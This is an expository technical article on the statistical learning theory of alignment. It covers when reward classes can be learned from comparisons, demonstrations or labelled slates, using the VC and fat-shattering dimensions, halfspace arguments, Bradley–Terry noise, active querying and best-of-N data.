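# PAC learnability of alignment from preference data: which reward classes can be learned from finitely many examples

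## PAC learning and data about good responses

A generative model, such as a language model, takes a prompt and produces a response. The statistical theory of alignment studies when a learner can find good responses to prompts it has not seen. A *reward function* r(x, y) defines what counts as good by assigning a score to each response y to a prompt x. In the simplest case the score is binary, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The learner does not know this function. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers collect preference data because nobody can specify precisely what people want from a model's output. The learner therefore has to work from examples, and it matters how many it needs and whether any finite number is enough.

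Programs A to D are four responses to the prompt "write a function that returns the largest number in a list". Program A calls the language's built-in maximum. Program B sorts the list and returns the last entry. Program C walks through the list and keeps the largest number so far, starting from the first entry. Program D does the same but starts from zero, so it returns zero for a list of negative numbers. The true reward function gives 1 to A, B and C and 0 to D. It also gives 1 to an enormous number of other programs that differ from A, B and C in method, or only in spacing and variable names.

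If the reward function could be anything, examples on some prompts would carry no information about other prompts. Theorists therefore assume a *reward class*, a known set R of reward functions that contains the true one, r\*. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of all functions that a transformer with a fixed architecture can compute as its weights vary. With N weights of 32 bits each, that class has at most 2^(32N) members, so it is very large but finite.

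### The PAC definition

The standard of success comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who introduced *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984. The original setting is binary classification. Inputs x arrive independently from an unknown distribution D, and an unknown target function h\* gives each a label, 0 or 1. The learner sees m labelled inputs and returns a predictor h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from h\*(x) on a fresh input from D. In the form that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use, the definition runs as follows:

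A class H is PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a finite number m such that, given at least m examples, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor with error at most ε. The same m must work for every distribution D and every target h\* in H.

The smallest such m is the *sample complexity*. The ε allows for details of D that a finite sample misses, and the δ allows for an unlucky sample, such as one that repeats the same input many times.

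The definition fixes the sample size m before the distribution and the target, so m may depend only on ε, δ and the class, and the same m must work for every distribution and target. If m could depend on the target, a learner might need a thousand examples for one target and a billion for another, with no upper bound across the class. Since the learner does not know the target, nobody could tell in advance how many examples would be enough.

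The definition assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution D, so its guarantee doesn't cover a change in the kind of prompt users send. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David drop that condition and count only examples, as does most work on reward classes.

### Empirical risk minimisation and the VC dimension

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks a function in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If H is unrestricted, ERM can fail. For example, it may pick a function that returns the correct label for each training input and 0 for every other input. This function makes no mistakes on the training examples but can be wrong on half of all new inputs.

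ERM can learn any finite class H. Suppose that the target lies in H. A function with error above ε agrees with the target on one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and on all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). Summing over the class, the probability that some such function agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This bound is at most δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For a class of a million functions, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 369 examples are enough.

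Some infinite classes can also be learned from finitely many examples, so the size of the class is the wrong measure of how many are needed. Let x be the running time of a program in seconds, and let the label be 1 when x is below some unknown cutoff a. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs. ERM places its cutoff between the slowest program in the sample with label 1 and the fastest with label 0. Its error can exceed ε only if the sample misses one of two slices, each of probability ε, just below and just above the true cutoff. So log(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, or 106 for the same ε and δ.

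This infinite class can be learned from finitely many examples because it can produce only a few patterns of labels. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it realises every possible pattern of labels on them. Cutoffs shatter any single running time, since a cutoff can lie above or below it, but they cannot shatter two, because no cutoff rejects a program that takes 2 seconds and accepts one that takes 5. The *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large ones. It is 1 for cutoffs. It is 2 for intervals, which accept running times between two limits, because no interval can accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one.

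The central theorem of PAC learning is that a binary class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, in which case any form of empirical risk minimization (ERM) learns it. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces the result to a 1989 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, who connected the VC dimension to Valiant's model.

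A class with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable. Suppose a class shatters 2m inputs, D is uniform on them, and the learner gets m examples. At least half of the inputs stay unseen, and every pattern of labels on those is still possible, so the learner can only guess. For some target its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the VC dimension is infinite, this happens at every m. A class of finite VC dimension d, however, realises at most (em/d)^d patterns on m inputs once m > d + 1. That number grows at most polynomially in m rather than doubling with each new input, so a more careful version of the argument for finite classes shows that the class is learnable.

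In the *realizable* setting, where the target lies in the class, the theorem also gives the sample complexity as (d + log(1/δ))/ε, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. In the *agnostic* setting, the target may lie outside the class, the labels may be noisy, and the learner has to come within ε of the error of the best member of the class. The same classes are learnable, but ε² replaces ε in the formula, so the bound is about a hundred times larger at ε = 0.01.

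Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview* that these worst-case bounds are far larger than the amount of data neural networks need in practice, because the targets that force the bound may never come up. A finite dimension guarantees that the class can be learned. If the dimension is infinite, then for each sample size there is some target and distribution on which the learner fails, but learning may still succeed on the prompts people send.

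### One good response is enough

The definition carries over to alignment with responses in place of labels. Inputs are prompts, the target is the true reward r\* in R, and the learner's error is the probability that its response to a fresh prompt is bad. A reward class R is learnable from a given kind of data if, for every ε and δ, there is a single finite number of examples that brings the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every prompt distribution and every true reward in R.

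The guarantee must also hold for whatever produces the responses in the data. Joshi and colleagues require it to hold for every demonstrator, however they choose among good answers. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) have the learner pick from sampled candidates instead of generating its own response. They require the learner to succeed with every source that produces a good candidate with at least some fixed probability.

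Treating this as binary classification of pairs (x, y), where one learns r\* by ERM and then outputs a response the learned function accepts, solves a harder problem than necessary. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses and infinitely many prompts. Every reward function in the class accepts response 1 on every prompt, along with exactly one of responses 2 and 3, and the choice between those two varies freely from prompt to prompt.

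The reward function r\* cannot be PAC learned here. When each prompt is paired with response 2, the class realises every pattern of labels on those pairs, so its VC dimension is infinite. Answering prompts correctly takes no data, because response 1 is always correct. ERM can still fail on this class. On a prompt outside the training set, it may choose a function that accepts 1 and 2 when the correct responses are 1 and 3. A learner that then outputs 2 fails, even though response 1 would have been correct.

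Skalse notes that even in the classical setting, a PAC learner needs only low error and never has to identify the target. But low error there still means agreeing with the target on nearly all inputs. When a prompt has many good responses, the learner can be ignorant or wrong about almost every response and still answer perfectly. Someone who knows only that the built-in maximum works can answer the coding prompt without any opinion about B, C or D. A useful dimension for reward classes should therefore ignore disagreements that never force a bad answer. The alignment dimension of Hanneke, Wang and Xu counts only cases where the class leaves open which of two responses is the good one. Real-valued scores add a second complication, for which theorists use the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts only patterns realised with a margin.

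The agnostic setting also requires a definition of the best member of the class, which is no longer obvious. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues count a reward function as wrong whenever its set of good responses differs at all from the true set. Joshi and colleagues compare the learner's success rate with the demonstrator's.

### Five kinds of data

In binary classification, an example consists of an input and its label, and the label fully specifies the correct output for that input. When a prompt has many good responses, different kinds of data can reveal more or less about which responses are good. For the coding prompt, a learner might receive the following data.

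| Kind of data | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Programs A and D, with the label "A is better" |
| Labelled slate | Four sampled programs, say C, D, D and A, with the labels good, bad, bad, good |
| Demonstration | Program B |
| Full-set feedback | Every working program: A, B, C and all the rest |
| Yes/no feedback | The learner proposes D and receives the answer "no" |

In human preference labelling, annotators compare two answers that a model has generated for the same query and choose the one they prefer (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Developers then usually train a reward model to predict those choices. The format is simple, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it may hide how strong a preference is. With binary rewards and no noise, a strict preference for program A over program D shows that A works and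 D fails. Comparing A with B, which also works, is much less informative because their rewards are equal, and a tie alone doesn't show whether both programs work or both fail.

The programs in a *slate* come from a *reference policy*, a fixed model that in practice is usually a pretrained or fine-tuned language model. An automatic verifier can label each program by running it against a set of tests and recording a pass or a fail. Hanneke, Wang and Xu observe that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method for tasks such as mathematics and code, uses this kind of binary score. Each pair of a good and a bad program in a slate also provides a comparison. A slate contains only programs that the reference policy generates, so if that model never sorts a list to find its maximum, the learner gets no label for B. The theory also assumes that the labels are correct, but a real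 test suite without a list of negative numbers would pass program D.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. For each prompt, the learner sees one good response and gets no information about any other. If a programmer always uses the built-in maximum function to find the largest number in a list, the learner never sees that sorting the list also works, and it never sees a program labeled as bad. Joshi and colleagues stress that the learner need not imitate the programmer's habits, since any working program earns full reward.

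Nobody could write out every working program for the coding prompt, so full-set feedback is mostly a theoretical benchmark. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) use it in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* to study what a learner can do with the most information possible. Full-set feedback is more realistic when there are few good answers, such as two or three winning moves in a chess position. A learner with the full set can produce demonstrations or yes/no answers for itself, so any class learnable from either of those is also learnable from full sets.

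Yes/no feedback arises when a user reports whether an answer was acceptable, or when a proof checker accepts or rejects a proposed proof. It resembles a slate of size one, except that the learner chooses what to submit. A "no" can provide very little information. If one response in a thousand is good, the learner may receive 999 of them on a single prompt before finding that response, so Pour and colleagues exclude feedback that is only a yes or no from their study of prompts that arrive one after another. A "yes" is at least as informative as a demonstration, because it gives the learner a good response to that prompt.

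## Linear rewards and noiseless comparisons

Comparisons fit the classical theory most closely when the reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of features. A feature map φ(x, y) turns a prompt x and a response y into n numbers, and the reward is w·φ(x, y). The learner knows φ but not the weights w. For the coding prompt, the first feature could be the share of tests that a program passes and the second a readability score. The map φ can be a large neural network, as long as it stays fixed while the learner fits w.

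### From comparisons to halfspaces

An annotator who makes no mistakes prefers response y to y′ exactly when w·φ(x, y) > w·φ(x, y′). If z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), this condition becomes w·z > 0. Predicting comparisons therefore means learning a *halfspace*, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary passes through the origin because swapping the two responses turns z into −z and reverses the preference.

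These halfspaces have VC dimension n. They shatter the n differences z₁, …, z_n in which z_i has a 1 in feature i and zeros elsewhere, because w·z_i is then just the weight w_i, and the weights can have any pattern of signs. They cannot shatter any set of n + 1 differences. Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so a₁z₁ + … + a_{n+1}z_{n+1} = 0 for some coefficients, at least one of them positive. Suppose some w gave label 1 wherever a_i is positive and label 0 elsewhere. Then every term a_i(w·z_i) would be at least zero, and at least one would be strictly positive. But the terms add up to w·0 = 0, so no such w exists.

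*A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) gives a short exact argument for how many comparisons are enough when there are two features. Only the direction of z affects the label, so each difference becomes a point on a circle, and a weight vector assigns label 1 to a semicircle. A wrong weight vector gives the true semicircle rotated one way or the other, and larger rotations mislabel more of the circle. The errors therefore have the same two-sided structure as for the running-time cutoffs, so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are again enough.

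With three or more features, fitting the data gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The results of Kontorovich and Larsen imply that, for some distributions, a weight vector that fits all m comparisons can still have error of order (n/m)ln(m/n). The support vector machine removes the ln(m/n) factor by choosing, among the weight vectors that fit, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the training points. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that it needs only on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples, which no learner can improve by more than a constant factor.

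### The same recipe for other reward classes

This argument used linearity only to calculate the VC dimension. Any reward function r induces a *comparator*, which returns 1 on (x, y, y′) if r(x, y) > r(x, y′) and 0 otherwise. If the class of comparators induced by a reward class R has finite VC dimension d, then on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε noiseless comparisons are enough to predict new ones. Steve Hanneke proved this bound for every binary class of finite VC dimension in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), removing a logarithmic factor from earlier bounds.

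His learner takes a majority vote among members of the class, and the result may not match any reward function. Suppose three comparators rank three responses as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The majority prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, so the vote predicts every comparison, but no reward function induces it and no response is best. ERM always returns a comparator induced by some reward in R, but its sample bound keeps the logarithmic factor.

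In economics, *Recovering utility* (2023) likewise defines a VC dimension for classes of preferences and treats recovering a preference as learning a classifier. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) applies the same approach to rewards that combine the utilities of d people through a weighted power mean, a family that includes the ordinary average. When the weights and the exponent are both unknown, the comparators have VC dimension below 8(d log₂ d + 1), which is below 274 for ten people. Finding the best-fitting member of the family can still be hard because the optimisation problem isn't convex. Binary rewards raise a further complication because Hanneke and colleagues leave the comparator undefined on ties.

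### Predicting comparisons and recovering weights

The goal of learning may be to predict which response people will prefer or to recover the reward weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a definition that covers both. For a fixed noise distribution, a reward class is *PAC learnable from pairwise comparisons* if some algorithm meets the PAC definition with m(ε, δ) labelled pairs of responses as the examples and a reward function as the output. Each label is the sign of the sum of the true reward difference and a random draw from the noise distribution, which is always zero in the noiseless case. Learning is *efficient* if m(ε, δ) grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features.

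The definition leaves open what "error" means, and Ge and colleagues consider two measures:

- Prediction error is the probability that the learned and true rewards order a fresh pair differently.
- Recovery error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights. Since doubling every weight changes no comparison, they fix the scale by taking weights that are nonnegative and sum to one.

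Without noise, the halfspace argument shows that linear rewards are efficiently learnable for prediction, but recovery can fail on the same data. Suppose the two programs in every training pair are equally readable and differ only in the share of tests passed. Then every z has the form (z₁, 0), and the weights (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.3) both give w·z = z₁. Both fit any number of training pairs equally well, and both have zero prediction error because test pairs come from the same distribution. But they disagree about which program is better in a new pair with z = (−0.2, 1), where the first program's pass rate is 20 percentage points lower but the program is much more readable. The weights (1, 0.1) give w·z = −0.1, while (1, 0.3) give +0.1.

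Ge and colleagues prove that w can be impossible to recover. In their construction, one response scores higher than the other on every feature, so the label is the same for every w with nonnegative weights. The labels therefore can't distinguish a reward that puts all its weight on the first feature from one that puts it all on the second. For at least one of these two rewards, the learner's squared error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, at every sample size.

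This gap matters when developers train a model against a learned reward, because training changes which responses the model produces. Low prediction error on the old pairs does not guarantee low error on new kinds of pairs, but accurate weights limit the error in w·z on any pair to at most the size of the error in w times the length of z.

### Noisy labels

Models of annotator noise usually assume that people make more mistakes when two rewards are close. Ge and colleagues show that prediction is then no longer efficiently learnable over all distributions. Their proof uses a distribution that always returns the same pair, with so small a reward difference that each label is almost a coin flip. They derive a lower bound exponential in 1/ε, but their construction implies a stronger result. Because the difference can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of comparisons works for every distribution.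 The difficulty comes from measuring error against the true reward, which counts a wrong prediction in full however small the reward difference. If predictions were scored against the noisy labels, a wrong guess on such a pair would score almost the same as a right one, and the usual agnostic bound would apply.

Prediction becomes efficiently learnable again if near-ties are rare and the features are spread smoothly in all directions, with thin tails. Noise of a known form can even help to recover w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring y is a logistic function of w·z, so the strength of a preference can be inferred from its frequency. Ge and colleagues extend a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao to a wider family of noise models, showing that maximum likelihood recovers w to within a distance of order √((n + log(1/δ))/m). This requires the differences z to vary in every direction.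 They don't in the readability example, so noise doesn't help to separate (1, 0.1) from (1, 0.3).

### Choosing which pairs to compare

A learner that chooses its own pairs can ask about the missing trade-off directly. Suppose the weights are (1, a), with a between 0 and 1. A pair with z = (−0.5, 1) has w·z = a − 0.5, so the answer shows whether a exceeds 0.5. The next pair tests 0.25 or 0.75, and ten noiseless answers narrow a to an interval shorter than 0.001. Ge and colleagues run this binary search one dimension at a time and recover n weights to within ε using on the order of n log(√n/ε) queries. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) report in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that any method needs at least on the order of n log(1/ε) queries.

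With noisy answers, the learner of Ge and colleagues repeats each query and takes the majority answer. For logistic noise, the number of queries in their bound grows at least as fast as n/ε², the same rate as for passive maximum likelihood, although they present the result as a large improvement on passive learning. At six features and ε = 0.05, repetition alone multiplies the bound by about 32,000. The benefit of choosing pairs in this case is that the learner can cover every direction, including ones that passive data would miss.

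Free choice of comparisons also requires a suitable pair to exist. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that some prompt and pair of responses approximately realise any chosen direction of z. This is easy to satisfy for hypothetical outcomes in a table, but much harder for text whose features come from a neural network. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption by comparing only candidates from a fixed set. When n yes/no features describe each candidate, its method finds the best one with n² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, even if the set is exponentially large. The method doesn't need to recover w, because different weights can pick the same winner. Its computing time may still be exponential.

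Zilberstein and colleagues tested active comparison on 26 people, who chose between hypothetical outcomes of heart-transplant policy, each described by six measures such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. Fitting one person's weights took about 40 comparisons on average. The weights predicted 76% of ten further choices per person, and 91% when the researchers forgave mistakes on pairs whose fitted rewards differed by at most 0.1. A linear reward therefore described these people fairly well, and many of the misses were near-ties. In simulations, the binary search of Ge and colleagues needed about as few queries but lost the most accuracy under noise, because one wrong answer can make it discard the half of the search space that contains the true weights.

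### Cutting with batches of comparisons

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, apply the same idea of elimination to neural-network rewards for simulated robots. Their learner keeps the set of rewards that agree with the answers so far. It asks only about pairs of motions on which the surviving rewards disagree, so either answer eliminates some of them. If every answer is correct, the number of queries that guarantees prediction error ε is of order

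ζ(d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) log(1/ε).

Xie and colleagues assume that d, the VC dimension of the classifiers that the rewards induce on pairs of motions, is finite. The *disagreement coefficient* ζ measures how quickly the share of pairs on which almost-correct classifiers disagree grows with their allowed error. Each batch of answers at least halves the probability that the remaining classifiers disagree on a random pair, so ε enters only through a logarithm.

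A single false answer would permanently eliminate the true reward. The robust version therefore keeps any reward that agrees with enough answers in each batch, for example 8 of 10 when at most 2 can be false. The true reward is then never eliminated, but the bound on the number of queries doesn't apply to this version.

In experiments on six control tasks, a program compared motions by their true reward and randomly flipped its answers at a set rate. In a walking task, a standard method based on Bradley–Terry scored 444 with no false answers and 277 with 30% false. Batch cutting scored 459 and 417, compared with 473 for the true reward. With no false answers, the two methods performed about equally on several tasks. In the main runs, the researchers set the tolerance to the actual rate of false answers, which a developer wouldn't know, though setting it to 30% when the actual rate was 20%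 made little difference. Real annotators also tend to make mistakes on close pairs rather than at random. The theorem explains little of this success because the reward networks had more than 130,000 weights. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so the bound would require far more than the 300 to 1,500 comparisons used in the experiments.

### Spending comparisons on uncertain signs

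Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, return to linear rewards, with logistic noise and a fixed pool of pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must order every pair in the pool correctly, a goal between prediction and recovery. It keeps a confidence interval for w·z for each pair, and a greedy rule asks about the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most before it excluded zero. Many earlier methods instead ask about the pair with the widest interval, even if that interval lies entirely above zero and the preference is therefore already settled.

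The greedy rule can need far fewer queries than a method that uses only the widths of the intervals. Suppose there are n pairs, each differing in one feature, and all the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number b. The width-based method spreads its queries almost evenly and needs about n/b² of them. The greedy rule needs about n + 1/b², because it stops querying the easy pairs. For n = 100 and b = 0.1, the width-based method needs 10,000 queries and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second algorithm has a guarantee for every pool without exact ties, and the main term in its bound is within a constant factor of a lower bound when the true reward differences are bounded.

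Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless responses, fitting a linear reward to features from a frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, rewards learned with the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those learned with five other selection rules. The greedy rule also did better on average when the learned rewards were used to pick the best of eight new responses, but the confidence intervals for some of these gains included zero.

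## Real-valued rewards and noisy comparisons

The features of a neural reward model usually change during training, so a halfspace no longer describes its reward. The Bradley–Terry model of noisy labels still applies, because it depends only on the difference between two real-valued rewards.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced the model in 1952. For any reward function r, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ as

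P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 3 with probability 95%. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot show whether all the responses to a prompt are good or all are bad.

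The learner fits r by minimising the average *log-loss*, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response that won the comparison and y⁻ the one that lost. The loss is 0.05 if the fitted reward puts the winner 3 points ahead and 3.05 if it puts the winner 3 points behind. To minimise log-loss, the learner has to match how often each response wins, not just which one wins more often. When annotators choose one response over another 73% of the time, the expected loss is lowest if the fitted reward of the preferred response is 1 point higher.

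### Counting patterns with a margin

The VC dimension is a poor measure for real-valued rewards because it counts differences that are too small to matter. Suppose a class contains every reward function with values between 0.499 and 0.501. On any set of responses, these functions realise every pattern of values above and below 0.5, so the VC dimension is infinite. But a learner that returns 0.5 everywhere is never wrong by more than 0.001, and every Bradley–Terry probability in the class is within 0.05 percentage points of 50%.

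The *fat-shattering dimension* ignores such small variations. *How hard is learning to cut?* (Khalife and Lodi, 2025) uses a definition with a fixed margin γ > 0. A class fat-shatters the points z₁, …, z_t at margin γ if there are *witness levels* s₁, …, s_t such that, for every way of marking each point high or low, some function in the class is at least s_i + γ at each z_i marked high and at most s_i − γ at each z_i marked low. The dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest such set. Each point has its own witness level because rewards may vary around 0.5 for one response and around 6 for another. In the example above, fat(γ) is infinite for γ up to 0.001 and zero for any larger margin.

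For linear rewards, fat(γ) can be small even when there are many features. If every feature vector has length at most 1 and every weight vector has length at most B, then fat(γ) ≤ (B/γ)². To prove this, take t points that the class fat-shatters at margin γ, and give each feature vector a plus or minus sign. Averaged over all choices of sign, the squared length of the signed sum is at most t, so some choice gives a sum v of length at most √t. By fat-shattering, one weight vector puts the reward at least γ above a point's threshold at every plus point and at least γ below it at every minus point, and another weight vector does the reverse. Their rewards differ by at least 2γ at each point, with the sign of the difference matching the sign of the point, so the first weight vector minus the second has an inner product of at least 2γt with v. This difference has length at most 2B, so the inner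 product is also at most 2B√t. Hence t ≤ (B/γ)². With B = 5 and γ = 0.5, fat(γ) is at most 100, while the comparators on a network with 4,096 frozen features can have VC dimension 4,096.

Khalife and Lodi quote a lower bound by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett for classes with values between 0 and 1. In one case, with δ below 1/100, any learner needs at least (fat(5ε) − 1)/3.2 examples to bring its squared error within ε of the best function's. If fat(γ) is infinite at some margin, no finite sample is enough once ε is small. Conversely, a bounded class is learnable in this agnostic sense if fat(γ) is finite at every margin.

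### From rewards to reward differences

These results apply to a learner that receives noisy values of the function itself, but a comparison depends only on the difference Δr = r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Two standard methods extend a bound from the reward class to the class of differences.

The *covering number* of a class at scale α is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within α of one of them at every sample point. Its logarithm is at most of order fat(α/4), up to logarithmic factors. Suppose a list of functions approximates every reward to within α on the 2m responses in m comparisons. Subtracting each listed function's values for the two responses in a comparison then approximates every reward difference to within 2α. The covering number of the class of differences at scale 2α is therefore at most that of the reward class at scale α.

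*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit random noise. If each sample point is given a random sign, +1 or −1, the complexity is the average, over all assignments of signs, of the best correlation that any function in the class achieves with them. For reward differences, it is at most the sum of the complexities on the first responses and on the second responses. Applying the log-loss does not increase it, because the loss never changes faster than the difference. For the linear class above, the complexity is therefore at most 2B/√m, which is 0.1 for B = 5 and 10,000 comparisons. The average loss on the training data is then within about 0.2 of the true average for every reward in the class, apart from a term for δ. For comparison, treating every comparison as a coin flip gives a loss of 0.69.

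Both arguments give only upper bounds, and the number of comparisons needed can be far smaller. Suppose the reward depends on the prompt alone and can take any value between 0 and 1 at each prompt. This class has infinite fat-shattering dimension at every margin up to 0.5, but there is nothing to learn because the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt is always zero. The alignment dimension, which counts pairs of responses, is zero for the binary version of this class.

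### What the fit recovers

The bounds so far hold even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, but they do not explain what the fitted reward means in that case. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the distribution of the data, where each example is a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. For each prompt x and each pair of responses y and y′ that the data compare, this distribution determines the probability that y beats y′. Some reward function fits all these probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model if and only if there is a positive function h such that the odds of y beating y′ are always h(x, y)/h(x, y′). The reward is then log h.

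One way to guarantee this is to draw winners and losers independently for each prompt, for example by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The fit then recovers r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of y among winners and among losers. A response that the strong model produces four times as often as the weak one gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, whatever its quality. If a developer instead makes each winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent, and the preference model may be wrong.

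Pukdee and colleagues show that when no reward function fits the true preference probabilities, minimising the log-loss finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, which is zero only when the two agree. They average this divergence over pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the choice of pairs affects which model is closest.

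For example, suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each with probability 2/3. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% everywhere. If the data never compare 3 with 1, the fit puts 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, each with odds of 2 to 1. It then predicts that people choose 1 over 3 with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, but they do so only a third of the time. More comparisons of the same two pairs would not correct this.

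Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data by altering the preference probabilities so that no reward fitted them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward came about as close to that reward as it did on unaltered data. But the predicted preference probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 before the change.

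### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues also bound how many comparisons the fit needs when the true reward r\* lies in the class. They measure accuracy as the share of pairs from a test distribution Q that the learned reward orders correctly. It orders a pair correctly as long as the error in its estimated reward difference is smaller than the true difference |Δr\*|, which they call the *margin*. This margin is defined for a pair of responses under one reward, unlike the margin γ in fat-shattering, which is a scale for the whole class.

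*Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. For any two rewards f and g in the class, consider the ratio of the average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs to the variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt. The connectivity λ is the smallest such ratio over all f and g. If λ is near zero, two rewards can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree strongly on the test. For linear rewards, λ corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences z, which measures how much the data vary in the direction they cover least. This eigenvalue was zero in the earlier readability example.

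With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of the learned differences on test pairs is at most

(c/λ)(Rademacher complexity of the differences + √(log(2/δ)/m)).

The constant c grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that is 10 points better wins more than 99.99% of the time, so it is hard to tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 12 using the labels.

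The accuracy bound holds because, for any threshold k, a wrongly ordered pair has either a margin below k or an estimation error of at least k. The share of pairs with an error that large is at most the average squared error divided by k². For example, if 95% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.01, then k = 0.5 gives a bound of 5% + 4% = 9% on the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

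In synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues then trained linear rewards on a language model's frozen features, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all of these rewards on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
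|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest margins but did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety and have much lower connectivity to the test. However, connectivity matches performance only loosely. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but did slightly better. Four datasets that differ in many ways are also too few to isolate the effect of connectivity.

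### Best-of-N data

Developers often build comparisons by sampling N responses, picking the best as the winner, and taking the loser from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that raising N increases margins and reduces connectivity.

In the simplest case, the winner is the best of N samples from a model and the loser is an independent sample from the same model. The reward recovered for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as the best of N to its probability as a single sample. This reward preserves the true order, but its size depends on N even when the underlying preferences stay the same. With a large number of possible responses, the margin between a response at quantile F of the quality ranking and one at quantile F′ is about (N − 1) log(F/F′). Between the 90th and the 50th percentile, the margin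 is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response would then beat the second 64% of the time for N = 2 and 99.98% of the time for N = 16.

Connectivity falls as N grows because the winners come from a narrower group. A response from the bottom half of the ranking can win only if all N candidates come from the bottom half. This happens in a quarter of comparisons for N = 2 and in one in 65,536 for N = 16. With N that large, the data contain almost no information about how mediocre responses compare with bad ones. The bounds on connectivity in the analysis contain terms that shrink exponentially in N.

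In practice, the losing response is either a random one of the same N candidates or the worst of them. The better response then wins every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry model does not hold, and an unrestricted fit would push the reward differences towards infinity. For a bounded convex class, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards approach those of the independent case as N grows.

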